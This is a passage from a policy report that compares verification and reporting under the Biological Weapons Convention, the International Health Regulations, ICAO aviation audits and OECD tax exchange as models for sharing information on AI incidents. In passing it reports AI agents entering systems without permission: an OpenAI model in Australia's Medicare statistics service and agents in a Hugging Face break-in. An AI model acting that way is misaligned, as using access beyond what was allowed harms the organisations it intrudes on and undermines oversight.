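Several governments want to supplement the forms with voluntary transparency exercises, such as inviting experts from other parties to visit a laboratory. Switzerland told the 2025 session that these exercises had proved their value. A visit provides better evidence than a form because the visitors can ask questions and look around. But the host chooses whether to invite anyone and usually what to show them, so a visit is closer to peer review than to verification. Guthrie notes that some parties see the exercises as a distraction from formal verification, while others see them as a way to try out ideas for it.

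Switzerland and Panama also suggested that returns could become the basis of a verification system. Some forms would become binding declarations, which in Panama's version could help guide on-site inspections. Inspectors would then have a specific statement to check, as they do under some nuclear arms treaties.

A more modest proposal would let the Unit compile factual information from the returns. Its present reports only count them, and Switzerland wanted to add a qualitative part that would track trends and problems. Iran said the Unit should not use open sources. Under that restriction, the Unit could notice contradictions in a country's returns, but it could not use a scientific paper to identify a laboratory missing from form A.

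The parties tried to negotiate a binding protocol in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001. In 2022 they set up a working group to look again at verification, confidence-building and five other subjects. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in August 2026 delegates agreed on the whole section about confidence-building, including a compromise between changes to the forms and voluntary measures. They also agreed on most of a list of topics for a proposed new group on verification, but not on whether anything it produced could be legally binding.

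The Unit calculated that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. This figure may overstate progress, because agreement on each paragraph is provisional and lapses if the whole report fails. The group works by consensus, so any one delegation can block the report. Delegates had not settled the role of consensus in the new bodies or the powers of the annual meeting, issues that could determine whether those bodies achieve anything. Stiefel and Essix (2026), in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, questioned whether the group had made enough progress to finish on time.

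The last scheduled session is on 7–11 December 2026, and the report is to go to a review conference in 2027. Even if the December session succeeds, verification would still be a long way off, because the report would only propose a group to discuss it. According to CBW Events, the working group's chair warned in August that decisions that only start a process might have to wait until the 2032 review conference to be carried out. Until the parties agree on some form of verification, they will have to judge most of the information in one another's returns by what they can find out themselves.

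## Self-assessment, outside evaluation and reporting speed: the International Health Regulations

The Biological Weapons Convention has no body to check suspicious returns for its parties. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, the World Health Organization (WHO) can do part of this work by gathering reports of an outbreak from newspapers, doctors or other governments and asking the state concerned whether they are true. Since governments rewrote the Regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, they and outside researchers have measured countries' performance using self-assessments, visits by foreign experts and dates from real outbreaks.

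### Which outbreaks a government has to report

Every state must name a National IHR Focal Point, a contact point that WHO can reach at any hour. When officials learn of a possible threat, they have to work through a decision instrument in the Regulations' second annex. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* refers to four diseases that governments must report in all circumstances. These are smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, officials answer four questions:

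- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If they answer yes to any two, the government must notify WHO. It must do so within 24 hours of assessing the event, according to Article 6 in the amended text reproduced by the Council of the European Union.

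Officials can disagree in good faith about what counts as "unusual", but an outsider can at least ask a government which of the questions in the International Health Regulations it answered with no. An outsider could not do this under the Council of Europe's AI convention, because it has no such questions for deciding which information is "relevant and useful" and should therefore be exchanged.

The 24-hour limit for notifying WHO starts only after a government has assessed the event, and Article 6 sets no time limit for the assessment itself. Under the Regulations' first annex, governments are expected to develop the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but a government that takes two weeks and then notifies WHO the next day has still met the 24-hour limit. The AI incidents of 2026 raised the same problem of when a deadline should start. A compilation of proposals from WHO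 (2023) shows that India, the United States and New Zealand suggested limiting the assessment to 48 hours from when the focal point receives the information, and that Russia and Malaysia made a similar suggestion. The amended article does not include the limit.

### Asking a government about a rumour

Articles 9 and 10 let WHO act on information from sources other than the government concerned. WHO's staff assess this information and ask the government to confirm it. The government then has 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever information it has about the event. If it declines WHO's offer to collaborate, WHO may tell other governments what it knows when the risk is large enough to justify doing so. Other governments must also tell WHO within 24 hours about evidence of a danger abroad, such as an infected traveller arriving from another country.

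WHO's power to ask governments about unofficial reports makes official silence much easier to interpret. Once WHO has asked about a reported outbreak at a particular hospital, the government has to confirm the report, deny it or leave a dated request unanswered. A false denial is risky because doctors may talk and infected people may travel. WHO also uses this power often, because more than 60% of first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources, according to its long-standing estimate.

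WHO calls this procedure verification, which its *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines as a state's own confirmation of what is happening on its territory. WHO needs the government's consent to send inspectors. The unofficial reports are the only evidence in the procedure that the government does not control.

Unofficial reports can also be used to estimate roughly how many notifiable events a country had. Suppose WHO learns of 50 such events from unofficial sources, and the government had already notified it of 20 of them, or 40%. If the two sources found events independently of each other, the government's notifications should cover about 40% of all notifiable events. If it notified 30 events in total, the country had about 75 (30 divided by 0.4).

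The sources are never fully independent, though. Journalists and health ministries both tend to notice large outbreaks, so the 40% is probably too high. Censorship distorts the result even more. If a country's newspapers cannot report on disease, WHO might hear of only five events, and a government that had notified four of them would score 80%. An assessor should therefore publish the number of unofficial reports next to the percentage.

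### Wuhan, December 2019

The best-known use of this power is also the most disputed. The table reconstructs how WHO learned of COVID-19.

| Date | What happened | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December, or a few days later | The first known patient falls ill | Chinese hospitals |
| 27 December | A Wuhan hospital reports unusual pneumonia cases to a district health office | Chinese authorities |
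| 30 December | The city's health commission sends urgent notices to hospitals, and copies leak online | Anyone who saved them |
| 31 December | The commission announces 27 cases on its website; WHO's office in China finds the announcement | WHO and web archives |
| 1 January | WHO asks China for information | WHO |
| 3 January | China sends WHO information about the outbreak | WHO and China |

The later dates are fairly reliable because people outside the Chinese government recorded them at the time. ProMED, a mailing list for disease experts, had circulated the leaked notices by 31 December. The earlier dates depend on records that only Chinese institutions can access. A joint study by Chinese and international experts put the first known illness on 8 December, but the biologist Michael Worobey later argued that this patient fell ill on 16 December and that the earliest known case was a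 market vendor who became sick around 11 December.

In its first chronology, WHO wrote that the Wuhan commission had "reported" the cases on 31 December, which many readers took to mean that China had notified WHO. At the end of June 2020, WHO published a fuller version explaining that its own staff had found the announcement on a website. After this correction, China appeared to have only replied when asked rather than come forward.

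Whether China missed a deadline is also disputed. By 30 December, Wuhan was describing a pneumonia of unknown cause that needed urgent attention. A strict assessor would say that the outbreak was already serious and unusual, so China had to notify WHO by the 31st. China's defenders can answer that its experts were still investigating and that the 24-hour notification period had not started. China took about two days to reply to WHO, while the Regulations allow one day for a first reply. Michael Ryan, who ran WHO's emergency programme, nevertheless said that countries had 24 to 48 hours and that China had responded quickly.

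These dates don't show how much China disclosed. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January, but other countries could not see the sequence until 11 January. An assessor who timed only the reply of 3 January would miss that delay.

### Scores from officials and scores from visitors

Governments agreed to build the laboratories, surveillance systems and communication channels they need to detect and report outbreaks. They measure their progress in two main ways.

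| | Annual self-assessment | Joint External Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Mandatory every year | Voluntary, roughly every four to five years |
| Who scores | The country's own officials | Foreign experts, after the country has reviewed itself |
| Coverage | 15 capacities, 35 indicators (2021 edition) | 19 technical areas (2022 edition) |
| Scale | Levels 1 to 5, converted to percentages | Levels 1 to 5 |
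| Take-up | 184 states in 2021 | More than 100 countries by 2021 |

WHO introduced the outside evaluations in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. According to *Governing and Measuring Health Security*, the experts come from a list that WHO keeps and are not nationals of the country they evaluate. Most countries that have invited them are low- or middle-income. The evaluation resembles peer review more than verification, because the country has to invite the team and supplies much of the evidence.

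*Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes how officials in Sierra Leone score their own country at an annual workshop of two to three days. Officials from human health, animal health, the environment and national security discuss each indicator in small groups and present their evidence, and then the whole meeting agrees on the scores. Foreign partners such as WHO support the work. *A closer look at the international health regulations capacities in Lebanon* explains that, on the five-level scale, a country at level 3 can function nationally but is not very effective locally, and it reaches level 4 when it can deal with events both nationally and locally. Officials in the capital could easily overestimate how well distant districts perform.

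*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough comparison of self-assessment and outside evaluation. It covers 108 cases, from 93 states, in which a country completed both assessments in the same year between 2016 and 2023. WHO experts matched the indicators that measured the same thing, which gave 1,445 pairs of scores on a scale of 0 to 100. On average, officials rated their own countries 13 points higher than the outside evaluators did.

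The gap was 20 points in 2016–2017, which is one full level on the scale, and 6 points in 2022–2023. A 6-point gap would result if officials rated their own country one level higher than the visitors did on about three indicators in ten and agreed with them on the rest. The visitors and officials disagreed most about countries in the middle of the scale, partly because a score close to zero or 100 leaves little room for disagreement in one direction.

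Officials have an obvious reason to flatter their own country, but Bishowkarma and colleagues give other reasons why self-assessments differ from outside evaluations. Officials may accept that a capacity exists, while outside evaluators want to see that it works. The two questionnaires also used to define similar indicators differently, and the early self-assessment did not use the five-level scale. Some of the improvement since 2016 therefore reflects better-matched questions rather than greater candor among officials.

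The two assessments may also agree for a reason the study did not test. Sierra Leone's officials hold their workshop at the end of the year, so in a year when foreign experts have visited, they could copy the experts' scores. The two assessments would then not be independent. WHO staff wrote the comparison, and WHO runs both systems, although they published their method and the numbers behind it.

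By 2022–2023, average scores no longer differed significantly on 25 of the 28 matched indicators. This is weak evidence of agreement, because only 22 pairs of assessments came from that period, and a sample that small can miss real differences. One of the three indicators that still differed covered the work of the national focal point, the office that sends the notices, so anyone assessing information sharing should be especially careful with that score.

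A self-assessment can still be useful for comparing countries. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR)* found correlations of 0.51 to 0.79 between countries' scores for themselves and visiting evaluators' scores on matched items. Countries that rated themselves highly tended to get higher scores from the evaluators too, even if those scores were lower than their own.

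### Did prepared countries do better against COVID-19?

Researchers used the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether high scores predicted good results. They took scores from the outside evaluations and from the Global Health Security Index, a private ranking that scores countries from 0 to 100. The United States ranked first in 2019 with 83.5, and then recorded more COVID-19 deaths than any other country.

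*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, published in 2020, found weak positive correlations (0.31 and 0.37) between the two measures and deaths per million, so countries rated as better prepared tended to record slightly more deaths. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) did a much larger study of 177 countries up to September 2021. They adjusted infection and fatality rates for factors such as age, income and altitude, and compared them with 12 preparedness measures. None of the measures was meaningfully associated with either rate. Countries had fewer infections where people trusted one another and their government, and where there was less corruption.

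Critics replied that some countries counted their dead far better than others. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, divided reported deaths by estimates of total deaths to the end of 2021. High-income countries had reported about 75% of deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. If one country from each group had lost 1,000 people per million, their official figures would have been about 750 and 90, and the country with the better health statistics would have appeared to have a death rate about eight times higher.

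After correcting for this and for age, Ledesma and colleagues found that a 10% higher index score was associated with a death rate about 16% lower in the first 100 days after a country's first case. At 300 days the difference was about 10%, and the statistical evidence for it was borderline.

Undercounting cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Bollyky and colleagues also corrected for it, using estimates from the same institute in Seattle. The two teams studied different periods and adjusted for different things. Both relied on models to fill the gaps for countries with poor records, so neither result is as reliable as a direct count would be.

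How much age explains the differences between countries is also unsettled. In Bollyky and colleagues' study, age explained about 47% of the variation between countries in the share of infected people who died. However, Madden's *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (2026) found that adjusting for age hardly changed its ranking of countries. *The Global Health Security Index*, a paper on the ranking of the same name, found that the correlation between scores and deaths in 20 European countries changed sign between early 2020 and July 2021, so a single test of the index could have linked higher scores to either more or fewer deaths, depending on when it was done.

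In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) defend the scores on other grounds. They argue that responding well requires capacity, leaders who use it and a public that trusts them. In their view, governments designed the official assessments to find gaps in capacity and to hold one another to their obligations, and cannot reasonably hold one another accountable for good leadership. They add that, in an earlier study, the part of the private index most closely linked to lower deaths was the one covering government effectiveness and public trust.

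This is a reasonable defence of the scores as a checklist, but it means admitting that they measure what a government could do, not what it will decide to do. The other parties to an information-sharing agreement worry that a government will decide to delay bad news.

The scores were a better guide to record-keeping. A 10% higher index score was associated with a roughly 15% higher share of infections reported and an 11% higher share of deaths. Good laboratories and trained staff probably help a country know what it has to report. But countries published these figures anyway, so the result is weak evidence about whether a government would promptly send an embarrassing warning.

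### Seven days, one day, seven days

In July 2021, several experts proposed measuring how fast countries deal with real outbreaks. Their target, called 7-1-7, gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the health authorities and seven days to complete its early response. The early response consists of seven actions, including starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and informing the affected community.

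*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of the target in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials there selected 41 outbreaks and other health events from 2018 to 2022 and looked up the dates in their files.

| Step | Target | Median | Slowest case | Met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
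| Detection | 7 days | 6 days | 157 days | 54% |
| Notification | 1 day | 0 days | 24 days | 71% |
| Early response | 7 days | 8 days | 72 days | 49% |
| All three | | | | 27% |

Only 11 of the 41 events met all three targets, even though the medians look good. The countries did best with haemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa fever, where six of 11 events met all three, and worst with diseases such as measles and polio, where none of the ten outbreaks did. Officials recorded that the most common obstacle to detection was health workers not suspecting the disease, and the most common obstacle to notification was people finding an outbreak but failing to report it. A health ministry could not have learned from a capacity score which of these problems to fix first.

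The table applies the 7-1-7 measure to an invented cholera outbreak in a district that does not normally have the disease. Its last two rows add the duty to report to WHO, which is not part of 7-1-7.

| Date | Event | Interval | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The first patient falls ill | | | |
| 6 March | A clinic records a suspected case | 5 days | 7 days | Met |
| 8 March | The clinic tells the district health office | 2 days | 1 day | Missed |
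| 14 March | Officials complete the last of the seven actions | 6 days after the clinic's report | 7 days | Met |
| 16 March | The ministry decides that it must notify WHO | 8 days after the clinic's report | None in Article 6 | |
| 17 March | The ministry notifies WHO | 1 day | 24 hours | Met |

The country finished its response 13 days after the first illness but fails the overall target because the clinic was a day late. Another country could take 15 days and pass. Publishing all three intervals is therefore better than publishing a single pass or fail. The table also shows that "notification" in 7-1-7 means telling a health authority at home, so a government could meet the target in every outbreak without telling WHO about any of them.

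The start date needs particular care because, for a disease new to an area, it is the day the first known patient fell ill. Officials can establish that day only by looking back, and it often moves earlier as they find more patients. In Wuhan, if the hospital's report of 27 December counts as detection, it came 19 days after the earliest date proposed for the first case and 16 days after the date Worobey proposed. Both delays are more than twice the target, so detection missed the target on either date.

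Bochner and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot show how well the five countries usually perform. Officials chose events for which they had records, and the analysis included only those with complete dates for the first two steps. Badly managed outbreaks are probably the least likely to leave complete records, and outbreaks that nobody noticed could not be included. Officials also assessed their own work, though it is harder to misreport a date in a clinic's register than to inflate a score from 1 to 5.

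The incentives have changed since the trial. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports that WHO has made the target part of its current programme of work and that the Pandemic Fund, which pays for preparedness in poorer countries, has included it in its results framework. Once money or reputation depends on the dates, an outsider should compare a sample of them with laboratory and hospital records.

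### The amendments and their committee

Governments adopted amendments to the Regulations on 1 June 2024, and most states had to apply them from 19 September 2025. WHO gave an extra year to four states that had rejected an earlier round of amendments. A state could opt out of the 2024 amendments by objecting in time, as the United States did in July 2025.

The amendments create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and direct officials to use the decision instrument to assess clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause. They also require each state to have a National IHR Authority that coordinates implementation domestically. This could help with a problem that also affects the Biological Weapons Convention, where many contact points cannot make other ministries give them information. The amended text does not specify the authority's powers, so each state has to provide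 them in its own law.

A new committee of all the parties must meet at least once every two years. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*, the committee will track how governments implement the Regulations. Under Article 54 bis, it may help them learn from one another and cooperate, and it has a subcommittee for technical advice. But its role is "facilitative and consultative" only, and it must avoid punishing anyone. The article gives it no power to investigate a late notice or to rule that a government broke the rules.

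*The New IHR Amendments 2024* (NUS Centre for International Law, 2024) concludes from the negotiations that states can agree on matters that are not too contentious if nobody holds them strictly accountable. Downs and his co-authors would have expected this. A weak committee may still get more honest answers about missing staff and laboratories than a court would, but it is poorly suited to dealing with a government that has the information and prefers not to send it.

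The committee could make such delays more visible without new powers. WHO knows when it asked each government about an outbreak and when the government replied, so the parties could agree to publish the reply times.

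## Safety audits and accident reports: civil aviation

Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets technical standards for international flying, has audited how 187 of its 193 member states supervise aviation. By contrast, many governments have never invited foreign experts to check their health scores. ICAO's members have also agreed to investigate air accidents and publish what they find. Because crashes are hard to hide, outsiders can calculate what share of these reports members have published.

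### How ICAO audits a government

ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an audit covers a state's laws, resources and other capacities, but not airlines or airports. The auditors work through a list of *protocol questions*. There were 790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. Each question belongs to one of eight subjects, such as airworthiness or accident investigation, and to one of eight "critical elements", which range from having an aviation law to correcting the problems that inspectors find.

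Officials can first answer the questions themselves. ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024) shows them how to mark each one satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable, explain the answer and attach evidence. ICAO uses what they submit to plan its audits, but its auditors decide the result. The auditors look for evidence that a system exists on paper and produces results. On a question about inspecting airlines, for example, they might ask for the law, the year's inspection plan, some finished inspection reports and the letters telling an airline what to fix.

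A government fails an audit question if it can't produce enough evidence. That failure is a stronger sign of a gap than a "no" from the World Internet Conference, because the government knows the questions in advance and has every reason to produce the document.

After an audit, the government corrects the faults and ICAO checks the corrections. ICAO can check remotely for questions about laws, regulations and written procedures, but it has to send a team for most questions about what inspectors actually do. Where fighting or other dangers prevent a visit, ICAO can audit a state from its documents, as it did for Afghanistan and Iraq, but such an audit produces no score.

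Governments can still delay audits. Ten asked ICAO to postpone an audit or other planned activity between 2022 and 2024. ICAO now lists postponements and the reasons for them in a plan that all its members can read but the public cannot.

Governments were slow to let the public see audit results. *Going Public Again* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that when governments could choose what to release, most chose a one-page chart. Anyone can now look up a country's scores in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*, but the detailed findings go only to governments. The AI institutes could divide their results the same way when an evaluation is too dangerous to publish in full.

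### The effective implementation score

ICAO summarises an audit in a score called *effective implementation*:

effective implementation (%) = 100 × satisfactory answers / applicable questions

In an invented example, a state that has satisfactory answers to 520 of 800 applicable questions scores 65%. If ICAO then agrees that 40 of the 280 failed questions don't apply to that state, the score rises to 68% (520 of 760), although nothing has changed in practice. Many exclusions are legitimate. For example, a country that builds no aircraft needs no rules for aircraft factories. An assessor should still publish the number of excluded questions next to the score.

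The average score of 159 states rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. (A separate paper from ICAO puts the 2024 average at 67.7%.) States improved more at setting up safety oversight than at carrying it out. Scores for the five elements that cover laws, organisation, staff and guidance rose by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 3.7 points for the three that cover licensing, surveillance and the correction of safety problems.

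Some governments also appear to write their technical guidance for the auditors. In air navigation, ICAO found that governments often model this guidance on the protocol questions, and that it usually doesn't make clear what inspectors should verify or how. According to ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA*, a group of experts found that some of the questions had nothing to do with safety oversight, so a state's score partly reflected other abilities.

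A state's score can change a lot between audits. It rose in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15. ICAO takes the overall gain of 5 points as a sign that auditing works, even though 44% of the scores fell. Some of the gain may also come from how ICAO chooses whom to audit, which is based partly on earlier results. If it returns more often to states that did badly, some will improve simply because their first result was unusually poor.

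### Why one failure can matter more than the average

An average score can barely change when auditors find a grave failure. Suppose a government has satisfactory answers to 700 of 800 questions, and auditors then discover that it lets an airline fly without meeting the minimum maintenance standards. If this makes one more answer unsatisfactory, the government's score falls from 87.5% to 87.4%.

ICAO therefore separately flags a *significant safety concern* when a state lets the holder of a licence or other approval keep operating below minimum standards, which creates an immediate risk to international flights. ICAO identified 11 of these concerns between 2022 and 2024. At the end of 2024, nine remained open in six states.

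All member governments receive the details so that they can protect their own citizens, and they can restrict flights by airlines from the country concerned. That country's government therefore has a commercial reason to fix the problem quickly. Downs and his co-authors, who argued that demanding agreements need enforcement, would probably see this threat as partly why governments take the audits seriously.

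An AI agreement could copy the separate flag, because an average would barely change if a government answered its partners' routine requests all year but concealed one dangerous incident.

### Do higher scores mean fewer accidents?

ICAO's own evidence for the audits is a chart of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024. It projects later accidents by applying the lowest yearly accident rate from before the audits began to later traffic. Far fewer accidents happened than projected. ICAO acknowledges that better technology and other safety measures contributed to the difference. The projection also assumes that flying would have stopped getting safer in 1999 without the audits, which is very unlikely.

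A comparison between countries is a better test. An earlier ICAO report, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, claimed that effective implementation "was shown to correlate with accident rates". *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (Spence, 2013) compared states' compliance with ICAO standards to their airlines' fatality rates. States with higher compliance had lower fatality rates, and the link was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its airline industry. A 2015 paper of the same title, by Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, modelled fatality rates with negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts of rare events, and found that national income and population were also associated with them. Statistical significance makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show how many accidents another ten points of compliance would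 prevent.

The main difficulty is that accidents are rare. Airlines had 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal, according to TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026). If each accident is assigned to a single state, at least 185 of ICAO's 193 members had no fatal accident that year to compare with their audit scores.

At the 2025 world rate of 1.32 accidents per million flights, a small country whose airlines make 50,000 flights a year would have one accident about every 15 years. Even at five times that rate, it would have a 19% chance of having no accidents in five years. Rates for whole regions also vary widely from year to year. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reported that Africa's rate fell from 12.13 per million in 2024 to 7.86 in 2025, when the region had seven accidents. One more would have raised the 2025 rate by about 1.1, nearly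 as much as the world rate. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Oceania had the lowest regional rate in 2012, at 0.0, but this does not mean that flying there carried no risk.

Wealth is another difficulty, because a rich country can afford newer aircraft and better airports as well as inspectors. *Moving Up* (Barnett, 2013) found that fatality data for 2008–2012 were improving in the most advanced developing countries but not in the least developed. *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker) studied airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016. After controlling for the airlines' finances, it found better safety records where law enforcement was stronger, regulation stricter and air transport infrastructure better. The study supports the idea behind the audits, but it didn't test ICAO's score.

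The parts of the score may be more useful than the total.

| Average score in 2024 | West and Central Africa | Eastern and Southern Africa | Asia-Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 82.6% | 73.5% | 69.0% |
| Surveillance | 48.5% | 46.4% | 62.5% |
| Correcting safety problems | 35.7% | 37.6% | 57.1% |

Both African regions score higher than Asia-Pacific on having laws but much lower on putting them into practice. According to IATA slides on ICAO's website, African airlines had about 8.7 accidents per million flights in 2020–2024, compared with about 1.1 for Asia-Pacific airlines. Ranking the regions by their laws would therefore have put them in the wrong order for accident rates. The comparison is only suggestive, because the regions also differ in wealth and ICAO and IATA draw their boundaries differently.

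### What a government owes after an accident

The audits measure how prepared states are. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that established ICAO, requires states to share information. The state where an accident happens must normally investigate it.

| When | What the investigating state must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the states where the airline is based and where companies designed, built and registered the aircraft, and ICAO if the aircraft is large |
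| Within 30 days | Send those states and ICAO a preliminary report |
| Within 12 months, if possible | Publish a final report |
| On each anniversary, if there is no final report | Publish a statement on progress and any safety issues |

After the Air India crash of 12 June 2025, for example, India published its preliminary report in about a month. Searle (2025), in *Timely Accident Reports Strengthen Aviation Safety*, called it an important milestone toward a final one. India had to publish either the final report or a progress statement by 12 June 2026.

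Annex 13 asks for a final report within a year only "if possible". A state that takes longer but issues a proper statement on each anniversary has therefore complied, even though pilots elsewhere still lack the full findings. An assessor should count final reports and anniversary statements separately.

Many governments are poorly equipped to investigate accidents. Accident investigation has the lowest average score of the eight audit subjects, at 56%. Only 44% of states have an independent investigation authority, and fewer than 49% have effective procedures for finishing final reports and publishing them within 12 months. ICAO also reports that some national authorities choose not to release finished reports.

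### How many reports appear

*Infographic* (2026), from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), cites IATA's count that 63% of 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023 had completed reports, or about 128, leaving about 75 without one.

On its blog, IATA described the same figure differently, writing that 63% of reports were completed "in line with the commitments" that states had made. This wording suggests that the reports were also on time and met the standard. If the 63% includes reports that states finished years late, the share finished on time must be lower.

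IATA also has an interest in the result because its member airlines want the reports. But it isn't scoring its own conduct, and a government that disputes the figure can refute it by pointing to a published report.

The yearly figures in IATA's slides are easy to misread.

| Year of accident | Share with a final report by mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 77% |
| 2020 | 68% |
| 2022 | 53% |
| 2023 | 45% |
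| 2024 | 10% |

Investigators had more than six years to finish their reports on the accidents of 2018 but at most 18 months for those of 2024, which may explain at least some of the apparent collapse in reporting. IATA ended its main count at 2023 for this reason, though even in that count the later accidents had less time. A fairer comparison would use the share of each year's accidents that had a report exactly 12, 24 and 36 months after they happened.

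A count of this kind might also settle a difference of emphasis between ICAO and IATA. FlightGlobal's *ICAO indicates improving trend in timeliness and availability of investigation reports* describes a rising share of accidents with a published report, whereas IATA stresses how many reports are missing. The share can be rising and still be too low, so both can be right.

The missing reports may also be the ones other countries need most. IATA's analysts put an accident in a residual category when they can't classify it precisely, often because they have too little information. Since 2018, most of these accidents have come from Africa, which also has the highest accident rate. IATA links these unclassified accidents to weak compliance with Annex 13.

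Part of the problem may be that accidents have become rare. Airlines had one accident for every 268,703 flights in 2005 and one for about every 760,000 in 2025. IATA suspects that many states have lost the ability to investigate because they so rarely have to. The staff of a contact point for serious AI incidents could lose their skills in the same way, so governments would need to hold exercises between real incidents.

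### Why outsiders can count what is missing

IATA can calculate a percentage because it has a nearly complete list of accidents that doesn't depend on the investigating government. When an airliner crashes, passengers' families, the airline, its insurer and the manufacturer all know, and most of them are usually outside that government's control. An IATA task force also validates and classifies each accident before it enters the statistics.

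Annex 13 makes it easier to agree on a list of accidents because it defines an accident mainly by physical facts: someone died or was seriously injured, the aircraft suffered major damage, or it disappeared. Investigators may still disagree about how bad the damage was, and organisations leave out different kinds of small aircraft, so the denominator, the total number of accidents, is known only approximately.

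The advantage disappears with near misses, which Annex 13 calls *serious incidents* and also requires states to investigate. Two airliners that pass dangerously close leave no wreckage, and the passengers may never find out. ICAO found that only 38% of states had a proper process for investigating serious incidents. It blamed airlines and other companies that don't report them immediately, and governments that have no method for deciding which incidents are serious. Nobody can calculate a reliable publication rate for serious incidents, even though aviation has perhaps the best accident records of any field.

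Most AI incidents resemble these near misses. An agent can enter a server without breaking anything, and the only record may be its developer's log. Governments cannot make such events as visible as a crash. They also cannot quickly reproduce aviation's century of shared technical standards. Those standards began with a convention in Paris in 1919, and countries kept them up partly because their aircraft had to land at one another's airports.

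They could agree on a definition, however, if they based it on facts that outsiders can check, such as "an AI agent entered another organisation's system without permission", rather than on judgements such as "a significant risk to society". They could also require developers to keep logs for a fixed period, just as airliners carry flight recorders, and decide in advance who investigates. Under a rule like Annex 13's, Australia would have led the inquiry into the OpenAI model that entered its Medicare statistics service in June 2026, and the United States would have had to supply relevant information on request.

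The total number is already known for one small group of AI incidents, those that a victim has made public. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in of July 2026 before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, so neither OpenAI nor the American government could keep that incident off a list. An assessor could list all such disclosures from one year and calculate what percentage had led to a published investigation 12 months later. The percentage would cover only incidents that victims noticed and chose to disclose, and reporting of the rest would probably be worse.

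## Peer review of information exchange: tax and money laundering

Air crashes are public, so outsiders can work out which accident reports are missing, but tax authorities exchange information in confidence. When France asks Switzerland who owns a bank account, outsiders see neither the request nor the answer, and only French officials know whether the answer was prompt and complete. The international review of tax cooperation therefore collects feedback from the governments that receive the answers. It replaced a much cruder measure, a count of signed agreements, which tax havens easily satisfied.

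### Twelve agreements

Until 2008, most tax havens declined to sign agreements to exchange tax information. The financial crisis then made lost revenue a political priority for rich countries. On 2 April 2009, G20 leaders meeting in London threatened sanctions. The same day, the OECD published a list that sorted jurisdictions (countries, and territories such as the Cayman Islands that run their own tax systems) by how far they had implemented its standard for exchanging tax information. The categories became known as the white, grey and black lists.

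A jurisdiction moved from the grey list to the white list by signing 12 agreements that met the standard. ITPA, an association of tax planners, reported that the four blacklisted countries, Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay, moved to the grey list after only committing to the standard, and that by late September none of them had signed more than one qualifying agreement.

The rule didn't specify who the partners had to be. European Sources Online's *Luxembourg loses ‘grey list’ status* (2009) records that Luxembourg reached the threshold in July by signing an agreement with Norway. BFSB's *Aruba and the Netherland Antilles move to OECD white list* (2009) reports that the two Caribbean jurisdictions joined the white list in September after signing with seven Nordic economies, including Greenland and the Faroe Islands. The Nordic governments negotiated together, so a haven could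 get seven of the 12 agreements it needed from one set of talks. Tax Justice Network's *Tax Havens Using Nordic Jurisdictions as Shortcut to OECD White List* (2009) quotes David Spencer, an adviser to the campaign group, as saying there was no meaningful financial or trade movement with places such as Greenland. Agreements with Sweden or Denmark are harder to dismiss, because both have high taxes and wealthy residents.

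Tax havens also signed agreements with one another, but estimates of the share of such agreements differ. Tax Research UK's *The TIEA programme is failing* (2009), a post on a campaigner's blog, found that 24 of 180 agreements were between havens. The OECD's *Promoting Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2010) gave a similar percentage in defence of the programme. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), by the economists Johannesen and Zucman, gave a much higher one.

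| Who counted | Which agreements | Share between havens |
|---|---|---|
| Tax Research UK | 180 agreements signed by 10 November 2009 | 13% |
| OECD | Those signed between November 2008 and August 2010 | 12% |
| Johannesen and Zucman | Those that 52 havens signed in 2009 | Almost a third |

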